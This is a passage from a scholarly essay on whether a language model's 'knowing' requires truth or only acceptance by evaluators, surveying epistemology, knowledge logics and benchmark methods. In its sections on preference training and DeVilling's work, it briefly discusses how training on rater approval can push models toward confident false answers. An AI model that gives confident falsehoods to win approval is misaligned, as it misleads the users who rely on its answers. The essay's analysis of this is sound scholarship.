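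On MacFarlane's view, the sentence "Joe knows that his car is in his driveway" expresses the same proposition whoever assesses it. That proposition is true or false only relative to a possible world *w* (a complete way things could be), a time *t* and an epistemic standard *e*. The occasion on which somebody utters the sentence, which he calls the context of use, supplies *w* and *t*. The occasion on which somebody judges the utterance, the context of assessment, supplies *e*. Relative to these two contexts, the sentence is true if, in *w* at *t*, the car is in the driveway and Joe's position with respect to that fact meets *e*. A contextualist could accept all of this except that she would take *e* from the context of use.

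MacFarlane explains what it means for a claim to be true relative to an assessor in terms of what people commit themselves to when they assert something. An asserter must defend her claim when somebody challenges it, or else withdraw it. In his example, Linda says that Joe knew on 10 March that his car was in his driveway. If someone challenges her at once, she has to show that the car was there and that Joe's evidence met the relaxed standards of the moment. If someone challenges her later, when standards are higher, she still has to show that the car was there, but she also has to show that Joe's evidence met the higher standards. The change of standards makes it neither easier nor harder to show that the car was there.

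A user who says the model knows that antibiotics cure colds would likewise have to show that they do. She can't, so she must retract the claim, however relaxed the standards are. Doctors and users could have the kind of disagreement that interests MacFarlane only if the model's answer were true and they differed over how good its evidence had to be.

MacFarlane's evidence for this semantics comes mainly from retraction. In one of his cases, a witness, Sam, tells a judge that on 10 December he knew his car was in his driveway. The judge asks whether he could rule out theft at the time, and Sam admits that he couldn't. If accused of perjury, Sam could reply that he knew by the standards that applied before the judge mentioned thieves. MacFarlane thinks most people would instead concede that they had spoken falsely. He relies on his own sense of what ordinary speakers do, and some rival theorists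 explain the same retractions as mistakes by the speakers.

Even if he is right, retractions follow two patterns. When standards fall again, people go back to claiming the knowledge they had disowned, and Sam will soon tell his family that he knows where the car is. But a user who learns from her doctor that antibiotics don't cure colds won't go back to saying that the model knows they do, even after the doctor has left. On the acceptance reading she could say it, since most users still accept the answer.

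MacFarlane's semantics would support the acceptance reading only if assessors supplied the facts about antibiotics as well as the standard of evidence, but what antibiotics do to a cold doesn't depend on the assessor. He does think that the truth of some other claims, such as claims about what is delicious, varies with the assessor. If he is right, whether a model can know that liquorice is delicious may depend partly on the assessor's tastes, even though knowledge still requires truth.

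### Vouching for the answer

In *Knowledge and the Social Articulation of the Space of Reasons*, Robert Brandom (1995) keeps the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief, but explains each condition by what a person does when she takes someone else to know something. Taking him to believe it means attributing a commitment to him, that is, treating him as having staked a claim. Taking him to be justified means attributing an entitlement to that commitment. Taking his belief to be true means undertaking the same commitment herself.

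Brandom illustrates the difference with a candle. A man in a darkened room seems to see a candle ten feet in front of him. An observer knows that there is a mirror five feet in front of him and no candle behind it. She can agree that he believes a candle is there, and even that he has good reason to believe it, but she won't say that he knows it, because she doesn't believe it herself. On this account, someone who calls a belief true is agreeing with it, not attributing a further property to it.

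In the example of the cold, the users think the model has made a claim and is entitled to it, and they then make the claim themselves. The doctors may grant that the model got the claim from sources that are normally good, but they won't make it themselves. The two groups contradict each other about antibiotics, so they disagree about whether the model knows. Whether a model can have commitments at all is a separate question, which depends on the belief condition.

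This account treats the truth condition as somebody's endorsement, but it doesn't imply the acceptance reading, because endorsing a claim is different from reporting that one endorses it. A user who says that the model knows antibiotics cure colds is making a claim about drugs and viruses, and she is wrong if the drugs don't work. If she said only that she and the other users had approved the answer, that could be true whether or not the drugs worked. On Brandom's account, someone with no view about antibiotics can report the approval but can't say that the model knows, because she hasn't committed herself to the claim about antibiotics.

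Reliability works in a similar way. For Brandom, taking someone to be a reliable reporter of candles means accepting an inference from his belief that there is a candle to the conclusion that there probably is one. People who rely on a model make the same kind of inference when they treat its answer as a reason to believe something about the world. Inferring from the answer what other users accept would not help someone with a cold.

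Brandom also rejects the idea that the community has the last word. He says in a note that his talk of social articulation concerns the perspectives of the person who has a commitment and the person who attributes it, and doesn't privilege the community over individuals. A critic might object that this leaves only the users' endorsement and the doctors' endorsement, with no account of which is right. Brandom answers that different people's commitments can count as views of a reality that doesn't depend on any one perspective because people compare and correct them. In this short article he states the answer more than he argues for it, and refers readers to his book *Making It Explicit* for the detail. Even a reader who finds the answer unconvincing has no reason to conclude that the users were talking about their own approval.

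### A status that a community confers

The sociologist David Bloor and the philosopher Martin Kusch come much closer to the acceptance reading. Bloor defined knowledge, for the sociologist, as what people take to be knowledge. His reason for leaving truth out was methodological. In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), he argued that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of causes. Whether or not the model's answer about colds is true, a sociologist who wants to explain why users trust it might look at how confidently the model writes, how hard it is to see a doctor, and what users' friends have told them.

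In *Knowledge by Agreement* (2002), Kusch goes further and argues that the words "know" and "knower" mark a social status, as "head of department" does, and that such a status exists only because a community grants it. On this view, the users could grant the status to the model's answer and the doctors could refuse it without the two groups disagreeing, just as two departments can each appoint their own head.

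Even on these accounts, the users may not have done enough to make the answer knowledge. Bloor reserves the word "knowledge" for what a group endorses collectively, and thousands of people who each accept an answer privately may not have endorsed anything together. They might endorse it collectively if it became standard advice in schools and on pharmacy leaflets. The acceptance reading is less demanding, since even a single teacher can serve as the evaluator group.

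Bloor's reason for ignoring truth shows only that a sociologist can explain why people think antibiotics cure colds without deciding whether they do. The people she studies may still care whether they do, and a user deciding whether to take the drug plainly does care. Kusch's comparison with a head of department is more of a challenge, because it suggests that knowing is nothing more than having the status of a knower.

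### The scorer's last word

Some statuses consist entirely in what a group decides. Someone becomes head of department once the right people have followed the right procedure. Those people may have chosen badly, but they can't be wrong that the person they chose is now head. Other decisions are about facts that the decision doesn't create. When a jury convicts an innocent man, its verdict doesn't make it true that he committed the crime. So even if communities confer the status of knowledge, that doesn't show they can't be mistaken when they confer it.

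In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished final rulings from correct ones while arguing against the view that the law is whatever the courts say it is. In his example, people first play a game without an official scorer. They keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule, and sometimes they disagree. They then appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. A ruling now stands even if it is wrong, and it can be wrong because the scoring rule hasn't changed and the scorer's job is to apply it.

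Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses to say. No ruling in this game can be wrong, and the scorer has no rule to guide his decisions. A player who states the score before the scorer rules can only be guessing what he will say. Hart adds that an ordinary game can survive some honest mistakes by the scorer, but if the scorer regularly ignored the rule and the players put up with it, they would be playing a different game.

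Even if the group confers the status of knowledge, it doesn't follow that the group cannot be wrong, unless people use "know" as they would score a game of scorer's discretion, where the score is whatever the scorer decides. The way evaluators reach their decisions suggests that they don't. A careful user who wonders whether to accept the answer about antibiotics thinks about colds and drugs, or looks them up. If acceptance settled whether the model knew, she would have nothing to look up, and could make the model know by deciding that it did. The doctors who object are telling users that they are wrong about colds, not that they are wrong about whether they accepted the answer.

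A group can have the final say for a practical purpose without deciding what is true. The company that runs the model might show new users any answer that nine in ten previous users have approved. The users' ratings would then settle which answers appear, but not whether antibiotics cure colds. People could also invent a status that requires only approval, such as "user-approved answer", and a false answer could have it. A researcher can define "the model knows p" this way, but she would no longer be using "knows" in its usual sense.

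Kusch and Bloor could give a deeper reply, drawing on Wittgenstein's remarks about following a rule. Hart's distinction assumes that the scoring rule already settles what the score ought to be. But they can say that what counts as applying a rule correctly itself depends on what the community agrees to count as correct, so appealing to the rule only leads back to the community. This is partly right. The word "cure" gets its meaning only from human practice, and people may have to decide whether a drug that shortens a cold by a day has cured it. In such borderline cases, the community may be settling the rule as it goes along. But most cases aren't borderline. Given what "antibiotic", "cure" and "cold" already mean to both groups, taking the drug won't get rid of the virus, whatever the users agree. Someone who insists that even this depends on agreement is proposing a general theory of truth,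 which isn't specific to the word "know".

### Applying these accounts to language models

Arai and Tsugawa (2024) propose a general theory of truth of this kind for language models in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, where they interpret the models using Brandom's philosophy of language. On their consensus theory, a claim is true because of its standing among the users of a language, not because it corresponds to an independent world. They don't argue that knowledge no longer requires truth. But if "true" means something like "accepted in the shared practice", the two readings of "know" are nearly equivalent even if knowledge requires truth.

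The acceptance Arai and Tsugawa have in mind comes from how developers train conversational models. Human raters compare several answers to the same question and say which they prefer. Developers then train a second program, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of answer raters prefer, and adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Arai and Tsugawa treat negative feedback as a sanction, like the disapproval that teaches a speaker which claims she ought not to make, and conclude that this feedback grounds the correctness of a model's sentences.

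Preference, however, is a poor substitute for acceptance. For a question x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, training the reward model minimises the average of

−ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where r is the score and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity gets smaller as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. Suppose that raters have to choose between "Antibiotics cure a cold in a week" and "Antibiotics cure a cold in an hour". They may well prefer the first, and training will push its score up relative to the second, even if every rater thinks that both are false. Simple ratings of an answer as good or bad, which Arai and Tsugawa also mention, are closer to acceptance, but people can give a good rating for clear or friendly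 writing.

Arai and Tsugawa also struggle to avoid relying on independent facts. They imagine replacing every "Apples are red" in the training data with "Apples are rainbow-colored", and say that the model would probably come to believe this. They describe this as humans distorting truths about the world. But if human input settled what was true for the model, changing the input would change the truth rather than distort it. The example makes more sense if the colour of apples doesn't depend on what people write about them.

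Brandom doesn't give them much help on this point either. He denies that the community is privileged, and Arai and Tsugawa themselves quote his warning that a theory must leave room for the difference between what people do and what is correct. They hope to make room for this difference with another of Hart's ideas, the distinction between seeing a rule from inside a community and from outside. An outsider sees only how the members tend to behave, while a member treats the rule as a standard for her own conduct. But a member who takes the rule seriously will think it applies to her whole group, and so that the group can break it.

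*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio 2026) also starts from Brandom but reaches nearly the opposite view of the models. It argues that a language model has no commitments or entitlements of its own, and that its output has no standing until a human takes it up. Humans decide whether the output is correct and answer for the consequences. This resembles the acceptance reading because the output's standing depends entirely on the evaluators. But if a model can't undertake commitments, then by Brandom's test it can't know anything, even if its users accept its output.

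Brandom's own example is a parrot that squawks "that's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot is reliable, but it doesn't grasp what follows from something's being red or what would be evidence for it. Brandom says the same of a thermometer, and of a toddler who announces that the house is on fire without understanding that the family should leave. A current language model can say a good deal about what follows from a claim and what would count against it, so it doesn't fail this test as obviously as the parrot does. Fenoglio replies that no performance could be enough, because to have commitments is to occupy a position in a practice where others can hold one to account. He leaves open whether future institutions might give an artificial system such a position. Arai and Tsugawa likewise leave open whether the models really use concepts in reasoning.

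The two papers also disagree about who can be an evaluator. Developers sometimes replace the human raters with another language model, and Arai and Tsugawa count the result as a system of norms with no humans present. Fenoglio holds that an exchange between programs does not count as communication until a human reads it or acts on it. A defender of the acceptance reading has to choose between these views before saying whether one model's approval is enough for another model to know something.

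None of these writers claims outright that "the model knows p" means that a group accepts p. Defending that position for AI requires combining Kusch's idea of a conferred status, Bloor's indifference to truth, and Arai and Tsugawa's idea that human feedback settles what is correct for a model. Adopting Craig's account of good informants or MacFarlane's account of shifting standards would also mean accepting that knowledge requires truth.

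She would also have to disagree with Fenoglio about mistakes that nobody notices. He writes that only the receiver of a model's output enforces standards of correctness, but enforcing a standard isn't the same as creating one, and his own example depends on the difference. In it, two people use the same model to write software by describing what they want in ordinary language. The experienced programmer catches the model's errors and ends up with a working program, while the novice accepts code that looks right but fails under inspection.

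## Accounts of knowledge written for machines

Computer scientists were defining knowledge for machines long before people could converse with language models. Some wanted to predict what a program would do without reading its code, while others wanted to prove what one computer in a network could determine about the others. Their definitions differ sharply on whether knowledge must be true, as do more recent definitions for language models.

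### Knowledge as whatever predicts behaviour

In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) tried to work out what a program has when it has knowledge by looking at how his colleagues in AI already talked. When they said that a theorem-proving program knew the distributive law, they meant that something in the program held the law and had helped select what the program did. When they said that a chess program couldn't avoid a tie because it didn't know about repeated positions, they meant that no amount of processing with its present contents would produce the right move.

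Engineers describe a computer at several levels, such as circuits, logic and program symbols, and can usually work at one level while ignoring the others. Newell proposed a further level above the symbols, at which a system is an agent with goals, possible actions and knowledge. The agent's behaviour at this level follows a single law. If the agent has knowledge that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent to work out its behaviour from this law.

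Newell's definition of knowledge doesn't require that what is known be true. Suppose a program plans routes for delivery vans, and its map still shows a bridge as open that the city closed this morning. The program sends a van over the bridge. An observer can predict this by ascribing to the program the goal of a quick delivery and the knowledge that the bridge is open. If he ascribed the knowledge that the bridge is closed, he would predict the wrong route. By Newell's definition, the program knows that the bridge is open, even though it is closed.

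Newell also writes that knowledge is about the world and that agents select actions on the basis of truths about it, which seems to require that knowledge be true. But he glosses "truths" as "propositions", which can be false. He also lists contradictions among the difficulties of representing knowledge in logic. True statements never contradict one another, so this difficulty arises only if some of the statements the agent works with are false.

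The ascription is correct if the program behaves as if it had that knowledge and those goals. This differs from the acceptance reading because nobody has to accept that the bridge is open, and the observer may even know that it's closed. Newell insists that his levels are more than an observer's point of view, and he presents the knowledge level as a scientific hypothesis that could turn out to be "dead wrong". An observer can therefore be wrong about what a program knows, and he finds out by watching the program rather than by consulting other observers.

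Newell's account is easiest to apply when the agent is right. His observer predicts what an agent will do by imagining himself with its goals, in surroundings they can both see, and asking what he would do. To predict the van's route, he must also imagine sharing the program's mistake. Most people would say that the program *thinks* the bridge is open, but Newell's definition uses the word "knowledge" whether the program is right or wrong. That is convenient for someone who only wants to predict the route, but it hides whether the program is right, which matters a good deal to the driver.

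Newell told his audience that AI had come to use the concept in this way but that "this is not the way the rest of the world uses the concept". His definition, like the sociologists', is technical, so evidence about everyday speech can't refute it, but it also doesn't show that a machine can know a falsehood in the ordinary sense.

Newell also needed a way to separate what an agent knows from what is the case. In a puzzle he takes from the computer scientist John McCarthy, Mary and Mike have the same telephone number, Pat knows Mike's number, and Pat dials it. A program should conclude that Pat has dialled Mary's number, but not that Pat knows Mary's number. Newell models Pat as an agent with her own store of knowledge, which is separate from the program's other facts and can contain wrong numbers.

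### A logic in which only truths can be known

Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and their colleagues developed a different account, mainly for computers that communicate with one another. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) extends it to people who supervise machines and applies it to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. An agent can be a robot, a processor or a human being. At each moment it has a local state, which contains all the information available to it. A global state consists of all the agents' local states and the state of the environment at one moment. An agent can tell two global states apart exactly when its own local state differs between them.

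The definition of knowledge follows from this. An agent knows p in global state s if p is true in every global state that the agent can't tell apart from s. Logicians write "the agent knows p" as K p, so the definition is:

An agent knows p at state s (written K p) if and only if p is true at every state in which the agent's local state is the same as in s.

Moses and Shamo give the example of a car with a warning light for low brake fluid. Let p be "there is enough brake fluid", and suppose only two states are possible.

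| | Brake fluid | Warning light | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State A** | Sufficient | Off | True |
| **State B** | Critically low | Off, because the bulb has failed | False |

The driver sees the same thing in both states, so she can't tell them apart. In state A there is enough fluid, but she doesn't know it, because she can't rule out state B, where there isn't. Now suppose the dashboard also shows when the bulb has failed, so that she can tell the two states apart. In state A she can now rule out B, so she knows that there is enough fluid. In state B she still doesn't know this, because it is false in B, the only state she can't rule out.

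With either dashboard, the driver never knows p in a state where p is false. The same is true of any agent. An agent's local state in s is always the same as its local state in s, so s is always one of the states that the agent can't tell apart from s. Logicians call this property reflexivity. If K p is true at s, then p is true at all of those states, including s. So K p → p holds at every state, for any p. Moses and Shamo call this the Knowledge Axiom.

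Reflexivity ensures that K p implies p, but it can fail if we define K p by the states that an agent considers possible instead of the states that it can't tell apart. Suppose the car has a computer whose program assumes that the bulb works. When the light is off, the computer considers only state A possible, even if the car is really in state B. Since p is true in A, K p is true in B, even though the fluid there is critically low and p is false.

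Much of the logic survives this change. If the computer has K p and K(p → q), it still has K q. It never has both K p and K(not p), because it always considers at least one state possible. In state B, K(K p → p) is also true, because K p → p is true in state A, the only state the computer considers possible. The computer is therefore committed to the claim that if it knows there is enough fluid, then there is enough, even though that claim is false in state B. The main change is that K p no longer implies p, which leaves a standard logic of belief.

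The definition of K doesn't mention evaluators. A mechanic's agreement that there is enough fluid makes no difference to whether the driver knows it. But the designer has to decide which states to include. If she forgets that bulbs fail and leaves out state B, her model will imply that a driver who sees no light always knows there is enough fluid. K p → p still holds at every state in the model. But if the real car has a dead bulb and no fluid, it is in a state she never considered, and her claim that the driver knows is false.

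The choice of states affects what counts as knowledge, much as the standard of evidence does in MacFarlane's theory. Suppose a designer wants to apply K to a language model that answers "Canberra" when a user asks for the capital of Australia. She could include a state in which Australia moved its capital after the model's training ended. The model and the question would be the same in that state, so the model wouldn't know that Canberra is the capital. If she leaves the state out as far-fetched, the model may know it. The more states she includes, the harder it is for the model to know something. But no choice that includes the actual state allows the model to know that Sydney is the capital.

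Moses and Shamo use "knowledge" more loosely for human operators. They call an operator's picture of how a system works her "mental model knowledge", and say that it may come to include incorrect beliefs. They therefore set a separate requirement, soundness, which she meets in a given state if the facts she supposedly knows and the inferences she can make there are true. A designer who ignored this requirement and treated the operator's whole mental model as K would wrongly conclude that even a badly trained operator can't be mistaken.

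### What a factive machine can know about itself

A machine might know only truths and yet be unable to know that it does. Alexander (2018) proves a precise result of this kind in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*. His machine is a program that lists sentences of arithmetic and sentences about what it knows. K(φ) means that φ is on the list, and the machine is factive if every sentence on the list is true.

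A machine can list false sentences, so factivity is a further condition on it. A machine that lists every sentence isn't factive, because its list includes 0 ≠ 0. A machine that lists nothing is factive, since it lists no falsehoods. A machine that lists exactly the consequences of the usual axioms of arithmetic is also factive, but it doesn't know that it is, because those axioms imply nothing about its own knowledge.

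Alexander then considers machines that are factive and know basic logic, arithmetic and some principles of knowledge, including that they know whatever follows from what they know. He shows that such a machine can know that it is factive or which program it is, but not both.

The proof gives each program a code number, and the machine's own number is e. By a theorem of Kurt Gödel's, there is a sentence φ that is provably equivalent to "program e never lists φ". Suppose the machine knows that it is program e and that everything it knows is true.

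1. Because the machine knows it is program e, it knows that K(φ) is true exactly if program e lists φ, and so exactly if φ is false.
2. If φ were false, K(φ) would therefore be true. But everything the machine knows is true, so φ would be true after all. Hence φ is true.
3. The machine knows every premise in steps 1 and 2, so it also knows the conclusion, φ. Program e therefore lists φ.
4. But φ is true only if program e never lists it, which is a contradiction.

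Step 2 needs the premise that the machine is factive, meaning that everything it knows is true. A machine that doesn't know it is factive can't complete the argument, so the contradiction never arises. Someone outside who knows that the machine is factive can complete step 2 and learn that φ is true, even though the machine will never list φ. William Reinhardt proved a version of the theorem in 1986, but the assumption that the machine knows it is factive was implicit in his conditions. Alexander states this assumption explicitly, and constructs one machine that knows it is factive and another that knows its own number.

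The result shows that a machine can be right without being able to certify that it is right. This holds whatever K stands for. If the evaluator group were a program that checked proofs, and the sentences it accepted met the same conditions, it could not accept both a correct statement of which program it is and the statement that everything it accepts is true. But the theorem has little bearing on today's language models, which don't meet Alexander's conditions because they contradict themselves and overlook consequences of their own answers. He also warns at the start that his paper isn't about artificial intelligence.

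### Five definitions for language models

Fierro and colleagues presented their survey respondents with five definitions of knowledge from philosophy. They also rewrote the definitions for language models, replacing belief with high confidence.

| Definition | The model knows p if and only if | Philosopher credited | Does it imply p? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True belief** | p is true, and the model believes p and everything that follows from p, and believes nothing that implies p is false | Crispin Sartwell | Yes |
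| **Justified true belief** | p is true, the model believes p, and there is some rationale for p or for how the model arrived at it | Robert Nozick | Yes |
| **Intellectual virtue** | p is true, and the model believes p for a reason that comes only from truthfulness | Linda Zagzebski | Yes |
| **Correct prediction** | the model probably has knowledge, in the true-belief sense, of p and of its relevant consequences | J. L. Austin | No, it makes p probable |
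| **Knowledge bank** | the model includes p in its knowledge bank | Timothy Williamson | No |

Under the three definitions that imply p, a model doesn't know p if p is false. So we don't need to examine a model's confidence, reasons or motives to conclude that it doesn't know that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

The word "probably" weakens the prediction definition. The definition includes truth in what the model probably has, so a model could meet it when p is false, just as "it will probably rain" can be a correct forecast for a day that turns out dry. Fierro and colleagues describe Austin's own view as requiring *true* belief with true consequences, so the exception comes from their formal version. The exception has some plausibility, since engineers who believe Newton's laws of motion make excellent predictions about bridges, even though the laws are false at very high speeds. A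 definition based on prediction gives little help in deciding whether the engineers know the laws or only know that the laws are accurate enough for bridges.

The knowledge-bank definition would surprise Williamson. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he argues that nobody can define knowledge as belief plus some further ingredients. But he also holds that knowledge is factive, and he describes knowing as the most general factive mental state. There is no conflict between these claims. Everything red is coloured, even if nobody can define red as "coloured" plus something else. Fierro and colleagues are right that he treats knowledge as basic and explains belief in terms of it. They go wrong in calling his view relativist, with the truth of p depending on the agent, and in leaving truth out of the definition they give him. (Nozick is an odd choice for justified true belief as well. His own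 theory replaced justification with the requirement that the person's belief track the truth, so that she wouldn't have held it if it had been false.)

Without a truth condition, the definition counts whatever gets into the bank as knowledge. If the developers admitted only true statements, everything in the bank would be true because of their care, not because of the definition. If a panel of evaluators decided what went in, the definition would amount to the acceptance reading. Fierro and colleagues say that nobody, to their knowledge, has found a component inside a language model that holds only its knowledge. Some researchers have attached a separate "belief bank" to a model and optimised it to make the model's answers more consistent. But the statements in such a bank could be consistent and still false, for example that Sydney is the capital of Australia, that Parliament meets in Sydney,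 and that Canberra is not the capital.

The other definitions raise problems unrelated to truth. Fierro and colleagues show this with a small test of whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, knew that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that they are, and that they have fur, as mammals should. But it also answered that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so it failed the true-belief definition. It passed the justification test because, when asked for a step-by-step explanation, it defined mammals, listed the features that platypuses share with them, and noted that platypuses are an exception in some respects. It also passed the prediction test, since the belief that mammals don't lay eggs is usually right.

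All three verdicts assume that platypuses are mammals, so they differ only over how well a model's beliefs must fit together and what support they need. The failure is also debatable. People who say that mammals don't lay eggs usually mean that mammals generally don't, which allows for exceptions like the platypus. Few zoologists would tell a child who said this that she didn't know a platypus was a mammal. Even a strict reader might find the true-belief definition too demanding, because it requires the model to believe everything that follows from p, which no person or machine does. Newell's agents know all the consequences of what they know, so he faced the same objection. He answered that the knowledge level is only an approximation, and often a poor one.

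Checking a justification also requires knowing what is true. Fierro and colleagues accept the model's explanation only after establishing that its steps are correct, which requires facts about mammals. The virtue definition is harder still to test, because it requires a true answer for the right reason. In Zagzebski's example, a judge follows an impeccable procedure but convicts the wrong man on fabricated evidence. Someone then secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer, so the judge sentences the guilty man by accident. A team led by Eden Biran applied a similar idea to language models by discarding correct answers that a model could give without essential parts of the question, since the model seemed to be guessing.

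### Is a language model the kind of thing that can know?

In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul grant language models "instrumental knowledge", which they define by a set of abilities. They then ask how far it can amount to the ordinary "worldly" knowledge that people have. They suggest that a model that produces appropriate outputs may have learned the structure of a task, and that this structure may reflect real things and causes.

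A model can be good at continuing text and still produce false sentences. Suppose that most users of a travel forum write that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A model that predicts the forum's text well will continue "the capital of Australia is" with "Sydney". Its prediction of what the users will write is correct, but the sentence it produces is false. So if instrumental knowledge is only an ability to do a task well, a model can have it and still give a false answer, and anyone who wants it to imply truth has to add truth as a separate condition.

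In *LLMs don't know anything*, a reply to Yildirim and Paul, Goddu, Noë and Thompson reject the whole project. They write that a map doesn't know the way home and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. People know things and use these objects as tools, and a language model is a tool too. They also think that prediction can't lead to an understanding of causes. Someone who sees light on a wall turn green, yellow, red and then green again can learn to predict the next colour without knowing that it comes from a traffic light outside, or what would change the sequence. People learn about causes by acting on the world and noticing what changes as a result.

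The two sides can agree that a model's answers are true and still disagree about whether it knows anything. Goddu and colleagues allow that a model's words may reflect the truth about physics or arithmetic, but deny that the model knows any physics or arithmetic. Their comparison with the abacus suggests that an answer's truth doesn't depend on whether people accept it, even though they say that a model's answers are truth-preserving only "by our lights". People decided that a bead on one wire stands for a unit and a bead on another for ten. Given that decision, the beads for seven plus five have to show twelve. If a bead sticks and the abacus shows eleven, the answer is wrong, even if a shopkeeper copies it into his accounts.

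The argument about causes is more persuasive against a system that only predicts text than against one that also acts. Developers now train models to write programs, run them, see whether they pass a test, and try again. Such a system at least gets information about the effects of its outputs. Goddu and colleagues could answer that the tests serve the developers' purposes and not the model's, since they hold that a language model has no tasks of its own. But that answer depends on their claim that tools can't be agents, which they mostly assert in their two-page reply. Newell's observer would treat a route planner as an agent because doing so helps predict where the vans go. Goddu and colleagues would say that a useful prediction doesn't make the planner a knower, and ordinary usage seems to support them on this point.

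Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, looks for knowledge in the structure of the model. She argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge, a notion she takes from the philosopher Martin Davies. Linguists have long used a similar idea to describe how speakers follow rules of grammar they cannot state. Davies sets three constraints on tacit knowledge. Roughly, a system's states must have a meaning (semantic description), they must have parts that recur in related cases (syntactic structure), and a common inner cause must explain why the system treats those cases alike (causal systematicity). Davies denied that neural networks, which include language models, can have tacit knowledge. Budding replies that certain features of language models' design satisfy all three constraints.

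None of Davies's constraints concerns truth. A single structure inside a model might make it give Sydney as Australia's capital, place the Australian Parliament in Sydney, and send a traveller there to see the national government at work. That structure could satisfy the constraints as well as one that produced the right answers about Canberra. Budding wants tacit knowledge to help researchers describe, explain and intervene on models. Ignoring truth may be an advantage for these purposes, because an engineer who wants to correct the model has to find the structure that produces the error. But because such a structure can meet the constraints, "tacit knowledge" is an awkward name for whatever meets them unless the definition also requires truth.

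### Outputs that work as claims to know

Some researchers leave open whether a model can know anything. In *The Polite Liar*, a preprint about why models make confident false statements, DeVilling (2025) cares only whether people can treat a model's outputs as knowledge claims, meaning assertions that come across as justified and reliable. "The capital of France is Paris" is a knowledge claim in this sense, whatever happens inside the model. So is "your package arrives Tuesday" from a model with no access to the delivery company's records, although that claim is unjustified.

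A false statement can play this role as well as a true one, so calling an output a knowledge claim doesn't imply that it's true. It also doesn't imply that anybody accepts it. A customer who believes the delivery date and waits at home on Tuesday hasn't given the model any evidence about the package. DeVilling worries that users' approval will diverge from the truth, because developers train models on the judgements of people who tend to prefer confident answers.

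The functional view also depends on what people ordinarily think a claim to knowledge implies. Someone who says it is known that a package will arrive on Tuesday is wrong if it arrives on Thursday, even if everyone had approved the date. So people who hold this view can set aside whether models have knowledge, but they still have to address whether knowledge requires truth.

DeVilling considers justification most important. If the package happened to arrive on Tuesday, the model's claim would be true but no better supported than before. He also distinguishes a model's internal confidence from the way it words its answers. In his example, a model has 70% confidence in each of its answers to fifty trivia questions, and exactly 35 are correct, so its confidence matches its record. But it words every answer as "The answer is X", so users who believe what they read will be wrong about fifteen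 of the questions. They can't tell from the wording which fifteen, and only someone who already has the right answers can identify them.

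## How knowledge is measured in language models

Researchers measure what a model knows by checking its answers against an answer key, the list of answers that a test counts as correct. People wrote that list, or wrote the programs that collected it, so a model's score depends on which answers they included.

### Filling in the blank

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, set the pattern for much of the later work. They said that a model knows that Dante was born in Florence, for example, if it can fill in the blank in "Dante was born in ___". Each model ranked about 21,000 words as candidates for the blank, and the main score was the share of blanks for which it ranked the word in the answer key first.

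Most of the words in the answer key came from Wikidata, a database that volunteers edit. Others came from facts about births and deaths that people had taken from Wikipedia by hand, from ConceptNet, a collection of common-sense statements, and from a set of reading questions. Google's BERT-large did best of the six models. On average, it put the word in the key first for 32.3% of the Wikidata facts, 19.2% of the common-sense statements and 10.5% of the births and deaths. It reached 74.5% on relations that pair each subject with a single answer, such as "capital of".

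Petroni and colleagues argue that such figures are a lower bound on what the models know, because different wording might have produced the right answer. The argument assumes that every right answer shows knowledge, but someone who always says "Paris" when asked where a Frenchman died will often be right without knowing where he died. A program that always gave the most common answers for each relation, whatever the subject, would have scored 22.0% on the Wikidata facts.

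Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested how robust the right answers were by adding a negation to each sentence or putting a misleading word, such as "Talk?", in front of it. The review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) reports that BERT's accuracy fell steeply under such changes, and that BERT could guess some answers from superficial cues in the wording. It also reports that further training on facts made BERT much more robust.

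These doubts are about whether a model believes p, or has any basis for believing it. Hardly anyone asked whether p was true. According to Fierro and colleagues, researchers in this area assume p is true because it comes from a database.

Some examples in Petroni and colleagues' paper show how much the score depends on the answer key. For "Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with ___", the keyed word is "Uganda", and BERT's first choice was "India", which is also true. (The researchers removed other answers from the ranking if their data listed them as valid, so "India" counts against BERT only if the data omit it.) For "A pond is for ___", the keyed word is "fish", and BERT chose "swimming". It is hard to say what fact about ponds makes "fish" correct and "swimming" incorrect. The acceptance reading fits this case rather well, because the score measures only whether BERT finished the sentence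 as a ConceptNet contributor had. In the Dante sentence, by contrast, "Florence" is in the key because Dante was born there.

### Consistent wrong knowledge

When a model's answers to a question vary, a single reply is weak evidence of what it knows. In *KScope*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore ask each question 100 times, in 20 wordings, and look at how the replies are spread over the possible answers. They call the most probable answer, or answers if several tie, the model's knowledge modes. A model's status on a question depends on how many modes it has and whether they include the answer marked correct in the answer key. The invented reply counts below are for a three-option question about the capital of Australia.

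| Status | Condition | Replies: Canberra / Sydney / Melbourne |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent correct knowledge** | One mode, which is the keyed answer | 90 / 6 / 4 |
| **Conflicting correct knowledge** | Several modes but not every option, with the keyed answer among them | 47 / 45 / 8 |
| **Absent knowledge** | Every option is a mode | 34 / 33 / 33 |
| **Conflicting wrong knowledge** | Several modes but not every option, without the keyed answer | 8 / 47 / 45 |
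| **Consistent wrong knowledge** | One mode, which is not the keyed answer | 6 / 90 / 4 |

Real replies rarely tie exactly, so Xiao and colleagues use a series of statistical tests:

1. If significantly more than half of the replies are refusals or fall outside the options, the status is absent knowledge.
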